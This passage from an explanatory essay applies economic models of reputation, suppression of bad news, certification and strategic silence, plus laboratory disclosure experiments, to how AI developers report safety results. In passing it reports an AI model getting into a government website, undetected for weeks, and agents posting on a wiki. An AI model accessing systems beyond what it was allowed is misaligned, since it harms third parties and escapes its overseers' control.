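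The reverse holds if outsiders learn from good news. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) also studied breakthroughs that prove high quality. A breakthrough is worth most to a firm with a low reputation, so firms invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. AI developers face both kinds of news. Benchmark records resemble breakthroughs and safety incidents resemble scandals, so reputation should push little-known developers hardest towards capability, and push developers already known for safety hardest towards more safety. Developers with bad safety reputations should then have the least incentive to improve safety, although outsiders would most want them to.

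Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that eBay sellers who receive negative feedback become more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This is consistent with sellers who stop trying after their first negative feedback, though sellers who were bad all along could produce a similar pattern.

### When the firm can pay to hide it

Hauser (2023), in *Censorship and Reputation*, added suppression to this model. While its quality is low, the firm can pay k a year to keep all bad news from the public, or a share of k to hide the same share of the news. Outsiders know what suppression and investment cost, but they never see whether the firm is doing either. As long as no bad news appears, the reputation x changes at the yearly rate

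λ(a − x) + μ(1 − s) × x(1 − x)

Here a is the share of full investment that outsiders believe the firm is making, and s is the share of bad news that they believe it hides. The term λ(a − x) covers changes in quality that nobody sees. It pulls reputation towards 100% if outsiders believe the firm is investing fully and towards zero if they believe it isn't investing at all. The rest of the formula is the effect of silence. Reputation rises when no bad news appears, provided outsiders believe that some of it would get out. If they believe the firm hides all bad news (s = 1), this part is zero because they learn nothing from silence.

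The developer in the example starts with a reputation of 60%:

| What outsiders believe about the developer | Monthly change in reputation while no bad news appears |
|---|---|
| It invests fully and hides nothing | +2.5 points |
| It invests fully and hides all bad news | +1.7 points |
| It invests nothing and hides nothing | −1.7 points |
| It invests nothing and hides all bad news | −2.5 points |

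With these numbers, outsiders' beliefs about investment matter about five times as much as the silence. Reputation can fall even while the record is clean.

### When investment collapses

Suppression limits how much a developer can lose by having unsafe systems. However damaging a scandal would be, the developer can prevent it for k a year, so being unsafe never costs it more than k a year. This cost lasts only until the next shock. After discounting, a payment of k a year that ends at a shock is worth k/(r + λ) today, so D can't exceed k/(r + λ). Investing is worthwhile only if λD is at least c, which requires λk/(r + λ) ≥ c. Rearranged, the firm never invests if

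k < (1 + r/λ) × c

In the example, the right-hand side is (1 + 0.05/0.5) × 0.2 = 0.22. If suppression costs 0.20 a year, a year of safety work saves the developer at most 0.5 × 0.20/0.55 = 0.18, which is less than the 0.20 it costs. If suppression costs 0.25 a year, the saving can reach 0.23, which is more than the safety work costs.

The threshold is a little higher than c because the developer pays for safety work now and benefits only after the next shock. Impatience raises it further. A developer that discounts the future at 50% a year, perhaps because it must raise money soon, won't invest unless suppression costs at least 0.40. Longer gaps between shocks also raise the threshold. If shocks come only once in ten years, it is 0.30 at the original discount rate, which discourages safety research that takes a long time to produce results. If they come every three months, it is barely above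 0.20, and the developer invests roughly when hiding problems costs more than fixing them.

### Cheap, moderately costly and impossible suppression

Hauser found three regimes. The table applies them to the example developer, which starts with a 60% reputation.

| Cost of suppression | Highest average profit per year | Safety in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 a year | less than 0.05 | unsafe |
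| 0.25 a year | 0.75 | safe |
| Suppression impossible | at most 0.67 | safe with 82% probability |

A developer that outsiders knew to be safe from the start, and that paid for full safety work, would earn 0.80.

When suppression is cheap, the developer never invests. It hides its problems at first, but its reputation falls anyway because outsiders work out that it isn't investing. After about fifteen months its reputation is down to about a third, and a scandal would do too little damage to justify spending 0.20 a year to prevent it. The developer then stops hiding problems, and the next scandal permanently reduces its reputation to zero. It would have been better off unable to hide anything.

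Hauser gives three real-world examples of cheap suppression. The Sugar Research Foundation paid three scientists $50,000 to play down research linking sugar to heart disease, tobacco companies hid what they knew about cigarettes, and Exxon concealed what it knew about climate change. These cases clearly illustrate firms hiding problems instead of fixing them, but they fit the model's account of reputation less well. The tobacco industry knew about the hazards by 1963 and went on selling cigarettes for decades. In the model, outsiders know how cheap suppression is and become suspicious at once. If real outsiders don't know this, a firm can profit from hiding bad news for much longer than the model allows.

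When suppression is moderately costly, the developer invests in safety to avoid paying for suppression. If its systems are unsafe at the start, it hides scandals while it invests, until a shock makes the systems safe and there are no more scandals to hide. Outsiders never see bad news, and their trust rises to 100% because they correctly believe that the developer is investing.

When suppression is impossible, the developer also wants to invest, but its systems have a 40% chance of being unsafe at the start. If they are, the chance that a scandal arrives before an improvement is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. So there is an 18% chance that the developer falls into the reputation trap and stops investing, even though it was investing as it should. This is why outcomes can be better when suppression is moderately costly than when it is impossible. Hauser compares the developer in the moderately costly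 case to a restaurant that can hide a few bad reviews from its first weeks and so survives long enough to become good.

The table shows the best outcome in each regime, and moderate costs don't guarantee it. If outsiders don't expect a developer with a 60% reputation to invest, it may not, and its reputation then disappears. The advantage also shrinks as suppression gets more expensive, and in the example disappears once suppression costs about 3.3 a year. An impatient firm may prefer to be unable to hide anything, because its reputation then rises faster, as the first two rows of the earlier table show. Hauser suggested this in a 2016 working paper, *Promoting a Reputation for Quality*, as a reason a firm might hire an outside company to watch for ethical violations.

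The cheap and moderate regimes can look identical to outsiders for more than a year. Neither developer has any public scandals, but only one is working on safety. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by their records. They need to know what it costs each developer to hide a problem and to fix one.

### When the better firm hides more

In Hauser's model, bad news is conclusive because only low quality produces it, but careful developers have embarrassing incidents too. *A dynamic model of censorship* (Sun, 2024) describes an agent who is permanently either good or bad, and an evaluator who decides whether and when to dismiss the agent. Both types produce bad news, the bad type more often, and either can pay to suppress each item. Only the good type can have a success that proves its type. The evaluator's trust falls while no news appears, because a good agent might have succeeded by now.

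The good type has more reason to suppress bad news, because it expects to succeed eventually if it can stay in the job and it has fewer incidents to suppress. When the agent's reputation is high, both types suppress all bad news. In a middle range only the good type does, and at low reputations neither suppresses any.

Suppose an AI developer's reputation is the probability outsiders assign to its being careful, and that this starts at 60%. Careful developers have a minor incident every two years, and careless ones have two a year. If neither type hides incidents, an incident report lowers the reputation to 27%, and a regulator might wrongly drop a careful developer. If only careful developers hide incidents, a report proves that the developer is careless. Suppose also that careful developers have 2.5 clear successes a year and careless ones have none. Each month without news then lowers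 the reputation by about two points if neither type hides incidents, one point if only careful developers do, and five if both do.

In the middle range, then, suppression gives the evaluator better information. Sun showed that both types of agent can also gain if a single piece of bad news would otherwise have been enough to get the agent dismissed. If the reputation starts far above this range, the evaluator may lose more while both types hide everything than it gains later. When bad news is conclusive, suppression always hurts the evaluator and the good agent, because a good agent can't prove that it hid nothing. Suppression can also hurt the bad agent if it costs so much that the agent stops hiding news early, after already attracting suspicion.

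I would be cautious about taking comfort from this in AI. In Sun's model, incidents do no harm themselves and are only evidence about the agent. A real incident report can also help other developers fix the same flaw, and that help is lost when careful developers hide their incidents. AI safety also offers few successes that settle whether a developer is careful, which removes one of the good type's two reasons for hiding more.

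### Paying to prove quality

A firm can also pay to reveal good news. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) replaces the scandals in the Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn model with a certifier who will prove at any time, for a fee, that the firm's quality is high. If outsiders' expectations depend only on the firm's current reputation, certification leads to almost no investment in quality.

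In these equilibria, a firm invests, if at all, only when its reputation is zero. Its reputation falls after a certificate only if outsiders think it isn't investing. If they thought it was, its reputation would never fall far enough to prompt a new certificate. Without new certificates, nobody would find out whether the firm was investing, so it would stop.

Certification can then make good firms worth less. If a certificate costs 0.1 and the other numbers are as before, then in the equilibrium with investment the market expects a high-quality developer to renew it about every seven weeks. Renewals cost the developer around three quarters of its maximum revenue. It is worth 0.5, but would be worth 1.8 if no certifier existed. Cheaper certificates don't help, because the market expects them more often. Marinovic and colleagues call this an over-certification trap.

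An industry body can fix this by announcing certification dates in advance. Under the best schedule in the same example, a developer needs a certificate every six or seven years and permanently loses trust if it misses one. The developer then invests all the time, and its value is about 15.7 out of a maximum of 16. Shorter gaps waste money on certificates, while longer ones weaken the incentive to invest just after a certificate, when the next test is furthest away. If certificates are cheap, new developers that fail deserve more patience than established ones, since a new developer may have invested and been unlucky.

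American doctors had a similar dispute after the American Board of Medical Specialties shortened the interval for renewing certificates in 2014, from ten years to between two and five. More than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to restore the ten-year interval.

The seven-year gap is due to slow change in the example. If shocks came every three months, the gap would be about seventeen months. The more useful lesson for AI is that a developer choosing its own dates for safety reports may end up producing many reports but little safety. The result assumes that certificates reveal quality perfectly, which no current safety test does.

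### What carries over to AI developers

Sun's model, which treats a firm's type as fixed, fits a company whose attitude to safety comes from its founders. In that case, hiding an incident misleads outsiders but doesn't make the systems less safe. Hauser's model, in which a firm chooses its quality over time, fits a company that resets its safety budget each year. Hiding incidents then also lowers safety, and an old record of good behaviour loses value as the systems change. I think Hauser's model matters more for judging the next release, because the same company can spend heavily on safety for one system and skimp on another.

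In Hauser's model, bad news reaches the public unless the firm pays to stop it. This is harder to apply to AI companies, where much of the bad news stays internal without the company paying to suppress it. OpenAI could keep its agents' posts on the German developers' wiki quiet simply by saying nothing. If an incident has almost no chance of coming out, the developer doesn't need to suppress it and has no reputational reason to prevent it. Only other motives, such as conscience or fear of the law, would lead it to do so.

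Hauser's case for moderately costly suppression also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. In the example, a developer that starts with unsafe systems hides them for two years on average before they improve. If it couldn't hide anything, the public would either find out or get safe systems in about thirteen months on average. For a restaurant, the extra time might be worth it for better food later, but it looks much worse for an AI system that can break into other people's computers. Hauser accepts this exception, and writes that a policymaker worried about such harms may want to make suppression impossible even if firms then invest less.

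Hauser, like Marinovic and colleagues, also assumes that the firm always knows its own quality. But OpenAI didn't know for about eight weeks that one of its models had got into an Australian government website. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010) studies a firm that is as uncertain about its quality as its buyers are, and that learns about its product from its own past investment and from public news. Its "self-esteem", meaning its own estimate of its quality, drives its investment. The firm stops investing as its reputation nears the level at which it would leave the market.

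A developer can't pay to hide a problem it doesn't know about, so some scandals will get out that a better-informed developer would have suppressed. But a developer can also choose how hard to look for problems, and it saves money by not running a test. If outsiders can't find the problem either, skipping the test is the cheapest way to suppress it and, by Hauser's condition, the way most likely to crowd out work on safety.

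## A model of AI developers that go quiet before major releases

In Hauser's model, a developer pays to keep scandals from the public. In Buhai's model, the developer instead chooses how often outsiders hear anything about its system, good or bad, and can set that rate to zero. Buhai uses this to explain a common pattern at AI companies, in which a long quiet period ends with a large release, followed by a run of small updates.

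Buhai's paper, posted on 21 November 2025, is theoretical. It proposes tests on what developers publish, but Buhai has not carried them out. In February 2026, the index EconPapers listed no revision of the paper and no work citing it. The mathematical argument for going quiet shortly before buyers commit themselves mostly holds up when checked, provided that the developer makes a binding commitment in advance. The account of the releases themselves needs correction.

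### The hidden state and the publication clock

Buhai describes an AI system by one number, its state z, which only the developer can see. A low state can mean poor performance, high running costs or unsafe behavior. The state changes all the time:

dz = μ(z) dt + φ(z) dW

Over a short time dt, z changes by a predictable amount, μ(z) dt, plus a random amount, φ(z) dW, where W is a path made of countless tiny random steps.

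Outsiders learn about z only from what the developer publishes. Each published result is a noisy signal y = z + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has variance σ². The developer chooses λ, the average number of results published per year, but not what the results show. Buhai calls λ the publication clock. With λ = 4, results come out on random dates, three months apart on average. Publishing costs money, and the developer pays nothing while λ = 0. Outsiders can see λ, so they know when the developer has set it to zero. An announced period with λ = 0 is called a silence window.

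In Dye's model, silence is suspicious because managers hide only bad results. Under these assumptions, Buhai's developer can't choose which results to publish, so outsiders can't infer anything about the results from a gap. Even at an average of four results a year, 72% of months pass without one.

At any moment outsiders have an estimate m of the state and a variance v that measures how unsure they are. A new result changes both by Bayes' rule:

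new m = (m/v + y/σ²) ÷ (1/v + 1/σ²)

new v = 1 ÷ (1/v + 1/σ²)

Suppose outsiders' estimate is 0.6 with variance 0.04, and the developer publishes a result of 0.9 with error variance 0.04. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which is 25, gives a new estimate of (15 + 22.5) ÷ 50 = 0.75, with variance 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02. The estimate moves halfway towards the result because the result is as reliable as the earlier estimate.

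Between publications, the estimate m drifts predictably. In Buhai's worked case, it moves toward a long-run level m̄ at a rate of κ(m̄ − m), where κ sets the speed. If m̄ = 1 and κ = 0.5 per year, an estimate of 0.75 rises to 0.88 in about a year and a half with no publications.

### When buyers adopt

A buyer watches the estimate and chooses when to adopt the product, which it can do only once. Its gain from adopting is am − p, where a is the buyer's value for each unit of quality and p is the price plus the trouble of switching. The buyer discounts the future at rate r.

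Suppose no publications are due. If the buyer waits a little longer, the estimate rises and the gain from adopting grows at the rate aκ(m̄ − m). But the buyer also gets that gain later, which costs it r(am − p). At the adoption cutoff α the two are equal:

aκ(m̄ − α) = r(aα − p)

Solving for α gives

α = (κm̄ + (r/a)p) ÷ (κ + r)

With κ = 0.5, m̄ = 1, r = 0.1, a = 1 and p = 0.4, the buyer adopts once its estimate reaches 0.54 ÷ 0.6 = 0.9, where the gain from adopting is 0.5. Waiting would increase that gain by 0.05 a year, but a year's delay loses 10% of 0.5, which is the same amount. At an estimate of 0.8, waiting adds 0.10 a year and loses only 0.04, so the buyer waits, even though adopting would produce a gain at any estimate above 0.4.

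The cutoff is a weighted average of m̄, the level outsiders expect in the long run, and p/a, the level at which the buyer breaks even. In the example, m̄ has five-sixths of the weight, so raising the price by 0.1 raises the cutoff by less than 0.02, while lowering m̄ by 0.1 lowers the cutoff to 0.82. Buyers who expect less improvement adopt at a lower estimate because they gain less by waiting.

### What publishing risks near the cutoff

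Suppose the developer has reached an estimate of 0.88. If it publishes nothing, the estimate drifts to 0.9 in

(1/κ) × ln[(m̄ − m) ÷ (m̄ − α)] = 2 × ln(0.12 ÷ 0.10) = 0.36 years

or a little over four months. If outsiders' variance is still 0.02, another result would typically move their estimate by about 0.08. Say it is equally likely to take them to 0.80 or to 0.96. At 0.96 the buyer adopts immediately. From 0.80 the climb to the cutoff takes 2 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 1.39 years. The average wait is 0.69 years, almost twice as long as under silence. Good news can save the developer four months at most, and bad news costs it an extra year.

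Further from the cutoff, the same calculation favors publishing. When the estimate is 0.6 with variance 0.04, a typical result moves it by 0.14. Adoption then takes 2.77 years if the developer stays silent and an average of 2.64 years if it publishes once, because the estimate climbs faster from a low point and so recovers some of the loss from a bad result. With moves of 0.08, silence is the better choice only when the estimate is between about 0.85 and 0.90. Even at 0.88, a minor result that could shift the estimate by only 0.02 either way would not delay adoption on average. The motive to stay silent therefore applies to big benchmark or safety results and hardly at all to routine notes, although the clock in Buhai's model stops both kinds of publication.

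Silence also helps the developer by giving buyers less reason to wait. A buyer who can't undo a purchase has a reason to wait for a result that is due soon, since bad news might prevent a mistake. Regular publication near the cutoff would therefore raise the cutoff. Buhai shows that the cutoff barely moves if publications there are rare. But results are most useful to the buyer near the cutoff. At an estimate of 0.9 with variance 0.02, there is still about an 8% chance that the true state is below 0.7.

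Buhai explains the gamble in words and then assumes that the developer is silent near the cutoff. A full derivation would solve for the best publication rate at every state and estimate together, and would reveal two conditions the argument depends on.

One assumption in the model is that outsiders' estimate of a developer rises even when it publishes nothing. With m̄ = 1, a developer that starts at 0.6 and never publishes is adopted in less than three years. If the estimate fell during silence, as a developer's reputation does in Hauser's model when outsiders think it has stopped investing, staying silent would move the developer away from the cutoff.

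The other concerns what the developer knows. A result is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate only to outsiders, because the developer can see z. If it knows that its state is well above 0.88, it expects a result to help. In the example, it gains by publishing whenever it thinks its chance of reaching 0.96 is above about 74%. Developers with good systems would then publish, and silence near the cutoff would come mainly from those with weaker ones. Outsiders would be right to lower their estimate of a silent developer, and the problem would become Dye's again.

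A developer can avoid this by committing to silence before it knows how good its system will be. At that point the odds are equal, and it prefers to be quiet. Letting outsiders see the clock in real time isn't enough, because a developer with good news could restart it. Buhai allows for a commitment but also treats a visible clock as sufficient.

### Patches, pivots and their triggers

Buhai's developer can also change the state with a patch or a pivot. A patch is an easily reversed update, such as a hotfix, and costs K₁. A pivot is an upgrade that is hard to reverse, such as a new base model, and costs K₂, which is larger. Economists call the freedom to choose when to make such an investment a real option. Each upgrade has a fixed cost, so the developer does better to wait until it would make a real difference.

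The best policy has two triggers. When the state falls to the lower trigger β₁, the developer patches and the state jumps to a target z₁*. When it rises to the upper trigger β₂, the developer pivots and the state jumps to a target z₂*. In between, the developer leaves it alone. The following numbers are invented to fit Buhai's conditions:

| Upgrade | Trigger | Target | Cost | Firm's value at the trigger | Firm's value at the target |
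|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.2 | 0.4 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |
| Pivot | 0.8 | 0.6 | $4 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |

The firm's value V(z) is what its future profits are worth today, after upgrade and publishing costs, when the state is z. Between the triggers it satisfies

rV(z) = π(z) − k(λ) + μ(z)V′(z) + ½φ(z)²V″(z)

The left side is the return an investor would expect on the firm. The right side is current profit π(z), minus the cost k(λ) of publishing, plus the expected change in the firm's value as the state moves. V′ is the slope of V and V″ is its curvature.

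Six conditions then fix the two triggers, the two targets and the two unknown constants in V:

- V(β₁) = V(z₁*) − K₁ and V(β₂) = V(z₂*) − K₂
- V′(β₁) = 0 and V′(β₂) = 0
- V′(z₁*) = 0 and V′(z₂*) = 0

The first pair, value matching, requires that upgrading at a trigger be worth as much as waiting. In the table, $11 billion minus $1 billion and $14 billion minus $4 billion both equal the $10 billion that the developer is worth at the triggers. The second pair, smooth pasting, requires V to be flat at the triggers. A patched system lands on the same target wherever it started, so the value of patching now is a fixed sum, and if V sloped where it met that sum, the developer could gain by moving the trigger slightly. The last pair requires that landing slightly above or below the target bring no further gain.

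Higher upgrade costs make the developer act later and change the state more when it does. If the patch cost more, for instance, the developer might let the state fall to 0.15 and then raise it to 0.45. This is a standard result for investments with fixed costs, but Buhai proves it for a special case that can't exist, in which profit is the same at every state. The developer would then gain nothing from upgrading, so it would never pay to upgrade. The algebra also rules this case out, because the slope of V can be zero at one point at most, and the conditions require it to be zero at four.

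Buhai also adds debt to the model and finds that it can distort the timing of pivots but not of easily reversed patches. In the model, the resulting loss is limited by what a new owner would pay to carry out the harder upgrade after a default.

### Silence to stop wavering

Buhai's other reason for silence doesn't involve buyers. At a trigger, the developer is indifferent between upgrading and waiting, so it might choose as if by tossing a coin. Outsiders then couldn't predict its releases, and according to Buhai, this indecision also costs the developer money.

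Buhai argues that wavering can last only if fresh news keeps pushing outsiders' estimate back and forth across the critical point. During a silence window no news arrives, so the estimate follows a predictable path. If the developer announces a short window around each trigger, it upgrades exactly when the estimate reaches that trigger. Buhai calls this pattern a release ladder, with a patch at the lower trigger, a pivot at the upper one and no hesitation at either. A proposal for legally protected quiet periods rests on this result.

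Buhai's proof relies very little on silence. The first step shows that a developer can't randomize over any range of states, because one choice is strictly better on each side of the trigger. The developer might still randomize at the trigger itself, but the state never stays there, because the upgrade moves it away as soon as it arrives. Buhai notes that neither step depends on silence. The silence window keeps outsiders' estimate from fluctuating, but the triggers depend on the state, which the developer sees directly. A developer that kept publishing would apparently upgrade at the same moment.

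Buhai's condition on costs also seems to be backwards. The paper finds that silence windows are worthwhile when running the clock costs little. But publishing costs money in the model and silence costs nothing, so a higher cost of running the clock should make silence more attractive.

The gamble near the adoption cutoff is therefore the better of the two reasons for going quiet. A developer that goes quiet before a release to protect a nearly certain sale would be acting on that reason. Indecision about the release gives a developer no reason to go quiet, at least in this model.

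### What a silence window gives away

Buhai treats the lack of news as uninformative because the developer announces its silence, so outsiders expect it. This reasoning holds for the window near the adoption cutoff. The window's position depends on outsiders' own estimate, so they could work out when it would begin and learn nothing from its start.

The developer stops publishing when the hidden state is within a small window around a trigger, so outsiders who know this rule can infer from its silence that the state is close to one. Suppose their estimate is 0.6 with variance 0.04, the triggers are 0.2 and 0.8, and each window covers 0.01 on either side. When the developer goes silent, outsiders should put 82% probability on the state being between 0.79 and 0.81, and 18% on it being between 0.19 and 0.21. Their estimate rises to 0.69. If they also have a clue to which upgrade is coming, they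 know the state almost exactly. In the earlier example, publishing the result of 0.9 only halved their variance.

Buhai recognizes that the windows carry some information and argues that the effect vanishes as they get narrower. This is true on average over time, because the state is rarely inside a very narrow window. During a silence, however, a narrower window locates the state more precisely.

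Wider windows would reveal less, but Buhai proves the result only for windows narrower than an unspecified limit. The state crosses such a window quickly, so the theorem may not apply to silences that last for weeks. A developer could also tie its silences to the calendar, for example by publishing nothing in the first week of each quarter. The start of a silence would then reveal nothing about the state, but silences would no longer coincide with upgrades.

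When outsiders can't tell when a developer obtained its results, they have to draw conclusions from its silence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models a sender who may hold good or bad evidence. The sender publishes good evidence immediately, so a long silence makes outsiders doubt that any exists. Under one assumption about how outsiders react to an unexpected admission, the sender eventually publishes even bad evidence. By then outsiders think so little of the sender that the admission does little further damage, and it prevents the decline that continued silence would cause. However, for any given length of time, a sufficiently impatient sender withholds bad evidence for at least that long. A developer under pressure to raise money might therefore withhold a poor safety result until well after a model's release.

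Buhai leaves open what happens when outsiders can't fully see the clock, a question for later work that could change the main conclusion. The estimate drifts upwards during an announced pause, but an unannounced pause may suggest that the developer has nothing good to report.

### Releases that don't add up

The developer in Buhai's model can choose either upgrade at any state, so the firm is always worth at least what it could get by upgrading immediately. At both triggers it is worth exactly that much, so patching and pivoting must have the same net value, as Buhai's equations confirm. In the table, both leave the firm with $10 billion. If a patch could instead take the state to 0.6, the developer would pay $1 billion to reach a value of $14 billion, for a net $13 billion, and would never pay for a pivot.

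The equations therefore work only if a patch can't reach the pivot's target. That restriction is sensible, since a series of hotfixes doesn't turn an old AI model into a new one, but the conditions don't include it. Even with the restriction, six equations already determine the six unknowns, and requiring the two upgrades to have equal net value adds a seventh. This equation would hold only if the two upgrades' costs happened to be related in the right way. The natural fix is to limit where each upgrade works, so that a developer in trouble can't choose freely between them.

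Even more strangely, the pivot's target is below its trigger, so the developer pays $4 billion to move the state from 0.8 down to 0.6. Buhai describes the upper trigger as a "too-much" threshold, at which the developer has relied on its current architecture too long. This structure is common in models of cash management, where a firm can hold more cash than it needs. It makes less sense for a number that buyers want to be as high as possible. Companies don't normally use "major release" to mean one that lowers the quality of the system. A version closer to AI practice would give each architecture a ceiling that patches can't pass, and let a pivot raise the ceiling.

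The theorem that describes the release ladder puts the pivot trigger below the adoption cutoff (0.8 and 0.9 in the table). But the upgrades keep the state between the two triggers, so it never goes above 0.8. Outsiders who knew this could never believe that it averaged 0.9, so the buyer would never adopt. Buhai avoids the contradiction only by having outsiders update as though the state had no upper limit. Dropping the requirement that the cutoff lie above the trigger would solve the problem, and the derivation of the cutoff doesn't use that requirement.

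Outsiders in Buhai's model also don't learn from releases. They see published results and the setting of the clock, but not the upgrades. If they noticed a pivot, they would know that the state was now exactly 0.6, which is more than they could learn from any benchmark post. In reality, a launch is often the most informative event of the year, since customers can start testing the AI model. A developer that expected this would have to consider what its release would reveal as well as what to publish beforehand.

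### An estimate of the system

Buhai uses "reputation" to mean outsiders' estimate of how good a developer's current system is, not the probability that the developer is careful. The notation allows for different types of developer, whose systems can improve or decay at different rates, but the model gives every type the same rates to keep the mathematics manageable. Outsiders therefore learn nothing about a developer's type from its published results, and a developer that publishes a terrible safety result looks no more careless than before.

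This kind of reputation always recovers from damage. If a bad result lowers the estimate from 0.88 to 0.80, a buyer who had been about to adopt does so 1.39 years later without further news. Buhai's developer therefore doesn't face the reputation trap that, in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, makes firms invest, and it has no ongoing safety budget to cut. It can only wait, patch or pivot. Buhai's model can help explain when a developer publishes, but it is much less useful for understanding how a habit of silence affects the developer's care over safety.

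The model also uses a single state for performance and safety, so a strong coding score raises outsiders' estimate of the system's safety, and a report of dangerous behavior lowers their estimate of its coding. One clock governs the publication of both kinds of results, so the developer can't publish benchmark scores while holding back its safety report. The model therefore doesn't cover a release like that of Grok 4, which came out without a system card, unless the developer also publishes no performance results. Covering such cases would take two states and two clocks. Outsiders could then compare the clocks, and a pause in safety results alone would be a much worse sign than a pause in both.

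## Laboratory experiments on how people read silence

In most of the models so far, outsiders draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people do.

### The secret-number game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a very simple test with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds a computer paired the participants at random, one as sender and one as receiver, and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5. All five were equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half, and earned

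110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

The sender earned 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4 units whatever the number was, and so wanted the guess to be as high as possible. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 units, and a guess of 1 lost the sender 29. In most sessions, 200 units were worth a dollar.

If unraveling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 after silence. In some sessions, participants got no feedback between rounds, and either kept one role throughout or switched roles at random. In others, they switched roles and saw the true number after every round.

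| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who hid a 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Senders who hid a 2 | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Senders who hid a 3 | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Senders who hid a 4 | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Senders who hid a 5 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

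Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence, so it made sense for senders to hide a 2. Senders seem to have understood this, since those in fixed roles estimated the average guess at 2.27, which was almost exactly right.

With feedback, receivers mostly learned to interpret silence correctly. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, they guessed 2.19 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

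Jin and colleagues also asked receivers how often they thought senders had reported each number. Receivers believed that senders with a 2 reported it about 30% of the time, when the true figure was between 42% and 50%. Because they underestimated how often senders with middling numbers reported, they imagined too many 2s and 3s among the silent, which made silence look less bad than it was. An outsider who overestimates how often careful AI developers skip a safety report makes the same mistake.

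Other changes did little to reduce the error. Receivers in fixed roles lost about the same percentage when one more guess paid ten times as much. With ten possible numbers instead of five, they guessed 3.4 after silence when the truth was 2.6. Jin and colleagues repeated the version without feedback with 212 people at New York University, who guessed 0.45 too high, compared with 0.48 in the original.

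### How many trusting readers a developer needs

These results can be carried over, roughly, to the developer with a safety score of 20 out of 100. Suppose outsiders know that every developer has a score, and that scores are spread evenly. A share n of outsiders are naive, read nothing into silence and estimate the score at 50. The rest reason correctly and estimate a silent developer at T/2, the average of the scores below the disclosure threshold T. If the developer cares about the average of all these estimates, the threshold satisfies

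T = 50n + (1 − n) × T/2, which gives T = 100n ÷ (1 + n)

If no outsiders are naive, the threshold is zero, as in the original argument. If 25% are naive, the threshold is 20, so the developer in the example would be indifferent between publishing and hiding.

In the secret-number game, a naive receiver would guess 3 after silence, the average of the five possible numbers. Without feedback, the average guess was about 40% of the way from the true number to 3. With feedback, it was 16% of the way over the whole session and 2% in the last 15 rounds. If those percentages are used as the share of naive outsiders, the developer's publication thresholds are 29, 14 and 2. It would hide its result of 20 from an audience that behaved like the participants without feedback, and publish it in the other two cases.

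This calculation attributes all of the error to naivety, but some of it was confusion, since a few receivers guessed wrongly even when the sender had told them the number. Allowing for that, Jin and colleagues could only narrow the weight of naive beliefs to between 4% and 59% among fixed-role receivers without feedback, and to at most 14% among those with it. Most individuals were close to fully naive or fully sceptical, so it is reasonable to speak of naive and sceptical readers.

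### Feedback that doesn't settle the matter

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), 414 students played 30 rounds, each as either a sender or a receiver throughout. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A and 10% the letter D, with B and C in between, and in the yellow urn the proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and between 1 and 50 balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to one ball, or up to three in other sessions. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate. Receivers' estimates stayed too high, even though every participant got feedback after every round.

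When senders could show everything they had drawn, they showed only about two thirds of it. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who saw no balls gave probabilities 10 points too high in the one-ball game and 15 points too high in the three-ball game.

These results probably differ from those of Jin and colleagues because the feedback was less informative. In their game, a receiver who guessed 3 and learned that the number was 1 had plainly made a mistake. In the urn game, silence sometimes came from a red urn, so a receiver who said 40% learned little from any one round. Outsiders who judge AI developers get feedback more like that in the urn game. They may never learn what a missing safety report would have contained, and a model that causes no public trouble for a year may have been safe or lucky.

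Silence almost disappeared when senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, because nearly all of them had something good to show. When a sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of the red urn at 82%, which is what Bayes' rule gives if senders always show their ball. Receivers still put it at 64% when the sender had picked one A from 50 balls, although that A was almost no evidence, since even a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time. Selected evidence misled receivers about as badly as silence did, and they saw it far more often. This matters for AI because a developer with dozens of test results rarely has to be silent.

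In the one-ball game, Farina and colleagues classed 18% of senders as averse to deception. These senders showed good balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. They earned less, and their silence carried real information. This partly explains why compulsory disclosure helped so little in the researchers' simulation. Forcing senders in this game to show their ball left the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer at 0.32, and it rose only to 0.34 if receivers also read the balls correctly on average.

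### Experiments closer to unraveling

Other designs have produced much more disclosure. Unraveling takes several steps of reasoning, because a sender with a middling result has to foresee that everyone with a better result will publish. *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) made those steps easier by having senders in effect decide in sequence instead of all at once, and by lowering the cost of disclosure. Each change increased disclosure, and together they made it virtually complete. AI developers publish in sequence and can see what others have published, but their disclosure costs may not be low, especially when a safety report would help attackers.

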